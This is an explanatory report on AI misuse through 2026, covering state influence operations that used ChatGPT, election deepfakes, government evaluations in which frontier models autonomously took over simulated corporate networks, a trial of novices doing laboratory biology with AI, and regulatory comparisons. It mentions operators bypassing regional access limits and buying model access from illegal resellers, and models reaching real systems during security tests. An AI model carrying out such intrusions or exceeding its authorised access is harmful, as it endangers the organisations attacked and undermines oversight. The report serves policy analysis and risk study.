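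In May 2024, OpenAI reported on an early group of propaganda campaigns that had used its models. All of them mixed AI-written text with human work. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increased the volume of material and improved translations, but that operators would struggle without a credible way to put it in front of people.

The cases from 2026 mostly fit that description. On 8 October, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had acted against two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees'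 original research. The centre's main purpose was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators gained access using VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes an operation whose members used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, but they did use it for fake leaked documents and scripts of audio recordings. Fact-checkers examined some of these falsehoods, and officials publicly denied them, because they had reached so many people. OpenAI rates influence operations by how far they spread and put this one in Category 5, the first time it had disrupted an operation at that level.

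The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the US and Iran to online publications, using ChatGPT to write the pitches and polish the articles. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under these names in about a dozen outlets over 15 months. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators had less success with the batches of social media comments that ChatGPT wrote for them in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

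Comments had failed in the same way in an earlier operation, which OpenAI called High Five. A network posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. Most of those OpenAI found had no replies, likes or shares, and none had more than nine. OpenAI put the operation in Category 2, which means it was active on several platforms but there was little evidence that real people picked up its content. In August 2026 OpenAI described another Russian campaign, with a website of copied academic work and an index that ranked Russia favourably for its "sovereignty". It also appeared to have reached only small audiences.

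OpenAI concluded that the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The company has an interest in that conclusion, because it makes its product look less dangerous. It also knows only about operators who used its own models and got caught. A campaign that ran on an open-weight model would not appear in its records, and comments good enough to pass as real might attract more attention and less suspicion. Likes are also a poor measure of persuasion, since people can change their minds without liking a post. But the main finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's judgement alone, because the false claims that spread in Latin America had human staff and a front organisation behind them, much as they would have had ten years earlier.

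Elections raise a different problem, because most political persuasion is lawful and much of it is one-sided. A count of advertisements made with AI would include a street scene that a campaign generated instead of paying a film crew, which deceives nobody about anything important, along with a fabricated video of an opponent confessing to a crime. Nor is an advertisement necessarily deceptive because it lacks an AI label, since the generated part may be a minor detail such as the sky.

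Marchal and Xu describe two cases that are harder to classify. Some government officials used AI to address voters in languages they may not speak, without disclosing it. Listeners could easily have been misled, although about the officials' language skills rather than their policies. Activists used AI-generated voices of dead victims to argue for gun reform. Presumably no listener thought the victims were alive, so this was closer to a dramatic reconstruction than a lie. Google now requires election advertisers to disclose digitally altered or generated material. This helps voters who see the label, but it doesn't stop someone from posting a deceptive video anonymously on another site.

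### The British forecast for 2025

In 2023 the British government tried to predict these kinds of misuse in *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The document defines "highly likely" as a probability of 80 to 90% and "almost certain" as at least 95%, so we can check some of its predictions against what happened.

Its analysts expected fraud, impersonation, child abuse images and cyberattacks to be among the most likely harms. They thought it highly likely that criminals' use of AI would make such crimes more frequent and more sophisticated. They were right about abuse imagery, but the FBI's fraud data are only consistent with the prediction and don't confirm it, because nobody knows what losses would have been without AI. The analysts were almost certain that AI would let less sophisticated people carry out attacks previously beyond them, and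 the thousands of abuse videos look like a clear example.

Their forecast was less accurate on politics. They expected the risks to political systems and societies to become as significant as digital risks by 2025, but in the operations that OpenAI has described, AI-written material on its own has mostly failed to find an audience. However, they also forecast a gradual loss of public trust, which likes and replies don't measure. Their prediction that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 is too vague to be disproved.

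The central prediction was that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones. This holds for fraud, where criminals tell the same lies to more people with better forgeries. Even the fake meeting of 2024, the closest case to something new, used the old trick of posing as the boss to get a payment. Propaganda has also changed only in scale, and so far AI has mainly increased how much operators can write, not how many people pay attention. Sexual imagery is the exception. AI has made still pictures easier to fake, which is a change of scale, but offenders can now also produce realistic video of a real child they have never met.

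## Cyberattacks and biological weapons: what AI has added

Victims report fraud and fake images, so most of the evidence about them comes from records of harm. Companies and governments that restrict a model usually cite the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and much of the evidence about those comes from tests. Testers have a model attack a simulated network, or have novices attempt laboratory work with a chatbot's help, and record how far the model or the novices get. These tests don't show how many people will attempt an attack or how well a real target would defend itself.

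### What Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program used by many other programs. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic said the model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

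The maintainers of all three programs had fixed the flaws by the time of the announcement, so Anthropic could publish the details. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the document in April, but not that the flaw was serious.

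The figure of "thousands" therefore rested largely on the company's word. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it, and the same announcement set a price for using this one. Still, many of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and would have noticed a gross exaggeration.

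### Tests on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested models on the other parts too. In short exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

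Those exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network mentioned earlier, which it thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model achieved the six successes out of ten that Anterola and colleagues used. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial control equipment, which the first version had failed to complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a model's capabilities can jump without a new release. A rule that requires tests only when a company launches a new model could miss such a jump.

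AISI cautioned that the simulated networks were small and weakly protected, and that the model started with access to them. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests showed that Mythos Preview could attack a poorly defended business on its own once it had access, but not whether it could do the same to a well-defended one.

AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network had stronger protections, and its builders had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed.

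| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
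| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, while the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429, so the newer model cut both the time and the cost by more than half.

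Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) qualifies this result, noting that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, which an ordinary customer can't do. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

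Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that criminals could do real damage with the model. It consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. Stealth matters a good deal when defenders are monitoring a network, and in Irregular's tests of evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so stealth probably doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra was so much better at taking over a network.

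OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", the level above "High" in its scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the rating. Because Zero Energy is a single simulated network, the results are better evidence of the ability to plan and carry out an attack than of the ability to defeat many real critical systems.

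AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length, for tasks at which models succeed 80% of the time, was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact rate is uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those. But models now complete nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test has become too easy to measure them properly.

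### How soon open models catch up

A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can wait for an open model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the lag depended on the type of test. GLM-5.2, an open model from June, did about as well on short exercises as closed models from February, but on simulated networks it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November.

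The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the two Claude Opus models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude Opus.

These comparisons depend on the skill tested. In tests by the US standards agency NIST, the open model Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts to develop the most serious type of exploit, which lets an attacker hijack a machine. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is closer to the most capable models. Moonshot AI published its weights in November 2026, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger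 protections, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. By November, anyone could therefore download a model with roughly the hacking ability of June's best closed models, and no developer could monitor its use or withdraw it.

### Attacks on real organisations

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors using software that directs AI agents. Security experts originally designed this software to test their clients' defences. The attackers combined it with cheap open models, or with access to closed models that they bought from illegal resellers.

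One reported victim was the European Commission, in October. The attackers reportedly used Artex, software that the FBI has warned both criminals and state-sponsored groups use.

In the attacks the NCSC described, AI agents took over much of the work. They worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures, and attackers could run them cheaply against many targets. People had built the tools and decided to use them in attacks. The victims' own staff had usually left the weakness they exploited, such as a forgotten digital key. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

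Of the factors that determine expected harm, AI seems to have increased the number of attempts and the chance of finding a target's weaknesses more than the harm from each successful attack. The NCSC's annual review reached much the same judgement. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but probably not change their goals.

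It is harder to say whether total harm has gone up. In September, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Officials still took that view on 3 November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The "marked rise" was reported three weeks later. Both statements can be true, because attacks that use AI can multiply while the total hardly changes if existing attackers hand their usual work to an AI agent. As with the FBI's count of AI-related fraud, only a rise in all attacks, or in the damage they do, would show that AI had added harm.

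Some of the evidence that models can break into real systems comes from accidents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. The testers weren't trying to harm anyone, so this was not misuse. In most cases the models used basic methods to get in, which fits the NCSC's finding that attackers don't need new weaknesses when many old ones are still open.

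### The 2025 argument that the risk was moderate

Before these models existed, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at Cisco, made a good case for calm in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack, without mentioning any malicious purpose. They put these to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 or earlier. The models answered between 90% and 99% of the questions instead of refusing, but Claude's answers were correct only 55% of the time, GPT-4's 52% and Gemini's 33%.

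Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate despite those numbers. In their view, test scores don't measure whether criminals will adopt a tool or how much damage they will do with it. As a cautionary example from their own field, they pointed to the thousands of papers on subtly altering images to fool image-recognition software. People who want to fool a camera wear a mask instead, and the two found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical techniques in those papers to cause harm.

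Their verdict on chatbots rested on several premises, and the models of 2026 have overtaken some of them.

| Premise in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers ask a chatbot for help with single tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy with no human help | No |
| AI doesn't allow dramatic scaling or large savings | A median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and the NCSC finds AI agents cheap to run at scale | No |
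| Users need technical knowledge of their own | Attackers can combine ready-made software with models that work alone | Much less than before |
| AI speeds up known techniques and creates no new kinds of attack | The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind recent attacks | Yes, in the attacks observed so far |
| AI doesn't help attackers evade defences | The NCSC calls the agents noisy, and Irregular measured almost no gain in evasion | Mostly |

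The high rate of compliance is harder to compare with OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate, which comes from deliberate attempts to obtain forbidden help. The 2025 questions were ones that a system administrator might well ask, and a model that refused them would be useless to administrators. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals couldn't prevent this sort of misuse, and OpenAI's figure is consistent with that conclusion.

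They also said they would worry more if an open model without safety training answered far more accurately, or if freely available tools automated part of a ransomware attack. Open models have since become much more capable, and attackers have combined them with separate attack software, so "moderate" is out of date by the paper's own standard. Its central argument, that test scores don't translate directly into damage, has lasted better. If they did, the attacks that followed Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 should have been obvious by the summer, but the NCSC was still looking for them in early November.

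### Finding flaws in order to repair them

A maintainer who learns of a flaw writes a correction, called a patch, and sends it to the program's users. Once they install it, an attacker who finds the same flaw cannot use it against them.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start when it held Mythos Preview back from general release. It let its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software use the model to search their own code for flaws, and committed up to $100 million in free use. AI's effect on defence now shows in the number of flaws being repaired. One update from a large technology company can now repair hundreds, and the Linux kernel's maintainers repaired over a thousand in one month, as Martin reports from a speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne. A calculation of AI's marginal risk should count these repairs as a reduction,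 because each removes an opportunity that an attacker's model might have found.

But a patch protects only those who install it. A hospital running an old version remains open to attack, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, argued in September that AI would benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term. Organisations can't yet rely on AI to defend their networks unsupervised, while attackers can tolerate mistakes that a company could not accept in its own systems. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which followed the Zero Energy result, called on organisations to reassess their risk.

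Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so defenders with early access have that long to find and repair flaws. If they repair the worst ones in that time, a later open model adds less harm than one would expect from its test scores.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

There are no comparable records of attacks with biological weapons. Researchers have long known that models do well on written biology tests, and the best models outperform experts. Most earlier experiments with people were also written exercises, which asked participants to plan work or find information. The few that took place in a laboratory were short or involved no more than ten people.

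Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger experiment between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI.

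The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus as a laboratory tool, and it is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure of success would be how many people completed all three core tasks.

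Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, and there was no sign that it made them better.

But hardly anyone in either group succeeded, which makes the result much less informative than the number of participants suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. This null result rules out a dramatic effect, but AI could still increase the success rate enough to worry a government.

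### Signs of a smaller benefit

There were hints that AI helped with individual tasks, most clearly with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at it, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison deserves less weight, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, and when researchers test several tasks, one may look significant by chance.

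Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. Their best estimate was that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So the models probably helped people start and make progress without helping many more of them finish.

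Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. Someone who has never handled living cells may learn more from watching a person do it than from reading even perfect instructions. In one core task, the models also often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials, which novices were unlikely to notice.

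### What the trial can't settle about current models

The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, shortly before it ended, so by December 2026 the participants' AI tools were well over a year out of date. Over a similar period, hacking tests went from too hard for every model to too easy. Progress in laboratory work shouldn't be assumed to match that pace, because people still have to do the physical work. But the models also gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems, built for biology, that make fewer of these errors. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do.

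The trial also tested only novices, so it does not show how much the same model would help a trained biologist. It might be far more useful to one, because a trained biologist can spot wrong answers, ask more precise questions and fit suggestions into work that is already going well. But a trained biologist can also do more without AI, which leaves less for the model to add. There are far fewer trained biologists than people with an internet connection, so a model that helped only experts would increase the number of capable attackers much less than one that helped anyone.

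Participants also had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to connect the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask a person for help. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design or conduct.

### Information, materials, skill and intent

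Making a biological weapon requires information, materials, practical skill and the wish to cause mass death. The trial provides much more evidence about some of these requirements than others.

Both groups had the internet, so the trial measured what AI adds to information that anyone can already look up, which is the right baseline for marginal risk. The trial also tested practical skill, where most participants failed, more directly than any earlier experiment had. The researchers supplied the materials, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone obtain them. It also could not measure intent, because the participants were paid volunteers who wanted to learn laboratory work.

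The invented example of a rare attack, with expected harm of $100 million a year without AI, shows how much uncertainty remains. If AI improved a single stage of that attack by the trial's best estimate, expected harm would rise to $142 million, with a 95% range of $74 million to $262 million. These figures assume that attempts stay at ten a year. If AI led ten more people a year to try, by persuading them that they could succeed, expected harm would double even if the models gave them no real help.

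A cyberattack does not require a laboratory, and a model can now supply the information and skill for one and carry it out. Testing the model alone therefore gives a better measure of the danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

### How strong the evidence is for each claim

Some claims about how much risk AI adds are based on direct measurement. Frontier models without safeguards can take over simulated company networks on their own for a few hundred dollars or less, and open models catch up within months. Novices with mid-2025 AI did not complete core laboratory tasks noticeably more often than novices without it.

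Other claims extend those measurements to untested conditions. Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion in added cybercrime, basing part of their success rate on six successful runs out of ten on a network without defenders. Claiming that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-guarded bank would also go beyond what was tested, as would claiming that current models do or don't help novices with biological weapons. OpenAI's precautions over GPT-5 and biological threats were likewise based on a possibility it couldn't rule out, not on a measured increase in novices' success.

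A third group of claims depends on evidence that outsiders can't yet examine. Anthropic had good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, and an agency that handles break-ins can't publish its clients' records, so the public largely has to trust what they say about how serious most of Mythos Preview's discoveries are and how large the "marked rise" in attacks is.

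## How AI differs from earlier dangerous technologies

Much of the AI misuse described so far looks like misuse of earlier technologies. Fraudsters use AI to tell the same kinds of lies to more people, and the NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. But earlier technologies differed in how well governments could control them. Governments have kept nuclear weapons out of most countries for decades, while the US could not stop encryption software from spreading abroad.

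The table compares AI with those two cases on six features that affect how easy it is to misuse a technology and to stop that misuse. A hosted model is one that people use through a public service or restricted access.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software | Hosted AI model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Advanced chips, which the provider supplies | Advanced chips, which users can rent |
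| Skill needed | Large teams of specialists | Little | Little for computer work, more for laboratory work | The same, plus some skill to set it up |
| Copying and recall | Slow and costly to build | Free to copy, impossible to recall | Users never get a copy | Free to copy, impossible to recall |
| Harmless uses | Hardly any | Many | Very many | Very many |
| Traceable users | Yes, a few states | No | Yes, if the provider keeps records | No |
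| Value to defenders | Deterrence | High | High in software security, low against fake images | The same |

### Materials and skill

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Even so, enforcement took a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

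AI also has a physical bottleneck, but it limits training more than use, so it is less useful for preventing misuse. Companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and the US began restricting exports of such chips to China in October 2022. Using a finished model takes far less computing power. A full attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent of uranium, because the main techniques for building AI are public and rival states can match the frontier within months. That is slightly too strong, since knowing the techniques doesn't supply the chips, but it is right about potential misusers, who need only use a model that someone else has trained.

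Controls on materials can work even when the knowledge is public. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls on chemical weapons mostly cover banned chemicals and their ingredients, not information about how toxic they are or how to produce them. AI makes controls on materials more important because a model can easily supply such information. In 2021, two researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for poisons instead of medicines. Within hours, the model, running on a six-year-old laptop, had generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some with a higher predicted lethality than publicly known chemical weapons. An attacker would still have to make the substance, and companies that synthesise chemicals to order can screen their customers.

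Past attacks required very different levels of skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its earlier attempts with biological agents killed nobody. In computing, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, so unskilled hackers existed before AI. However, the tools of that period each did one job, while a current AI model can work out the next step on its own. Nobody has shown that AI has made a comparable difference in laboratory work.

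### Copying and recall

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, partly because it feared that criminals would use it to hide from the police. It investigated Zimmermann under the Arms Export Control Act for about three years before dropping the case. Protesters opposed the restrictions by wearing T-shirts printed with encryption code. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

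Files for 3D-printed guns spread in the same way. In May 2013 the US State Department told a group called Defense Distributed to take down its plans for a plastic pistol. People had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

Both cases show that an order to withdraw a file comes too late once the public has it, and the same is true of open model weights. Encryption turned out well because it protected far more people than it endangered. Whether a particular open model will do the same depends on what it can do, not on how easily people can copy it. So the exaggerated fears about encryption don't mean that governments should leave open models alone, although this is sometimes argued.

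A hosted model avoids the problem, because customers never get a copy to pass on.

### Harmless uses and help for defenders

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Criminals use both, but electricity's harmless uses are so valuable that nobody proposes rationing it to prevent crime.

Legislators have been more willing to restrict information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. It didn't affect chemists and curious readers, but most of the instructions stayed online.

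A provider of a hosted model can refuse one kind of request and answer all the others, which an electricity company cannot do. Selective refusal works best where dangerous requests are unlike useful ones, and worst in software security, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

Nuclear weapons are of little use to a defender except as a threat, because firing one can't stop another. Anderljung and Hazell note that missile defences can also make confrontation more likely. They see this as part of the reason governments concentrate on keeping the weapons away from people in the first place.

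Software security has a more encouraging history. For years, automated testing programs have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, including attackers, but the programs became mainly defensive tools because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing and organisations that pay for security funded much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need extraordinary treatment if society has already adapted to these programs.

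One answer is that the older programs only find flaws, while GPT-6.2 Astra found its way through an entire simulated network. The older programs also miss flaws, such as the one Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg. The history is a good reason to give defenders the new models, but a weaker reason to expect this change to go as well as the last one, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit wasn't smooth.

AI does much less to help people who appear in fake sexual images. A better image generator does not protect a child from a fake that someone else made.

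### Seeing who uses the technology

A textbook publisher doesn't know who reads its books, and a chemical supplier may record a sale but can't see what the buyer does afterwards. Some makers of commercial drones build in digital boundaries where the drone stops and hovers, but they can't tell from this why the pilot wanted to cross one.

The provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, refuse requests and keep a log that police can later use to trace a crime. It can also look for patterns across many requests, which Anderljung and Hazell think would make filters more precise, since one suspicious request is much weaker evidence of misuse than a hundred. Hardly any suppliers of earlier dangerous technologies could monitor their customers this closely.

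*AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model usually lacks the context to judge a request, so it will help some criminals and turn away some innocent people. Rescorla (2026), an internet security specialist, considers it impractical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing models, and rates safeguards on hosted models as only modestly effective. Close supervision also reduces users' privacy. Most people would object if a textbook publisher kept a record of every page they read.

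All of this supervision ends when a developer releases a model's weights openly. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, could easily switch off its safety filter.

How closely AI misuse resembles the misuse of earlier technologies depends largely on how the model is deployed. Providers can supervise a hosted model more closely than publishers, chemical suppliers or drone makers could supervise their products. An open model spreads like PGP or the files for a 3D-printed gun, and is just as hard to recall. The comparison is still inexact, because an open model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, while PGP only hid messages and someone still has to print the gun and fire it.

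### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean harmless or unimportant. In their 2025 essay, even a technology that transforms society, as electricity did, can be normal. They mean that AI is a tool which people can and should stay in control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy interventions nor technical breakthroughs. On misuse, their argument across several essays runs roughly as follows:

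1. AI causes harm when people put it to use, and a serious attack usually needs steps outside the model, such as obtaining materials or reaching a victim.
2. Society can block those steps, often with protections it already has.
3. Defenders can use AI too, so better models need not favour attackers.
4. Keeping capable models away from criminals is costly and rarely works for long, because somebody else soon offers a similar model.
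5. Governments should therefore put most of their effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting what companies may release.

The claim that misuse depends on steps outside the model is strongest for biological weapons, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. The claim is weaker for cyberattacks, since a model can now carry out many of the steps. It is weaker still for fake sexual images, where making the image is most of the offence.

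For phishing, *AI safety is not a model property* recommends email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. These tools can check a message without knowing who wrote it or why, which is hard for a chatbot to determine. But when a criminal phones a grandmother with a cloned voice, there is no email or web address for them to check.

Slow adoption of AI may not reduce misuse, although many readers take it as another reason for calm. New inventions usually take decades to change an economy because organisations have to rebuild their routines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, use this to explain why they expect gradual effects on work, but they don't rely on it for misuse. They write in the later essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. Slow adoption may even make matters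 worse, because a criminal can start using a new model immediately while a hospital is still waiting for approval to replace its old software.

They object to restrictions for two reasons. First, restrictions depend on a single barrier, which one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. AISI's estimates of how quickly open models catch up support this point. Second, the power to enforce restrictions would keep growing. In their terms, an intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens companies that aren't themselves causing the harm, or bypasses the usual checks on government. A restriction need not do all three, but a government that really wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading would have to control open weights and public services, and then control whatever technology came next.

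These are good reasons not to rely on restrictions alone, but weaker reasons to rely on resilience instead. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that most of that resilience still has to be built. Building it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which they think the US government is bad at providing. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies as poorly defended, so they do not claim that existing law and protections are enough.

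They argue against aggressive safety laws aimed at future superintelligence, not against laws on current harms such as deepfakes, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In September 2025 they expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. They acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

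By 2026 they had become more worried about attacks. In their essay on government intervention, written after the launch of Project Glasswing, they accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, because a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare.

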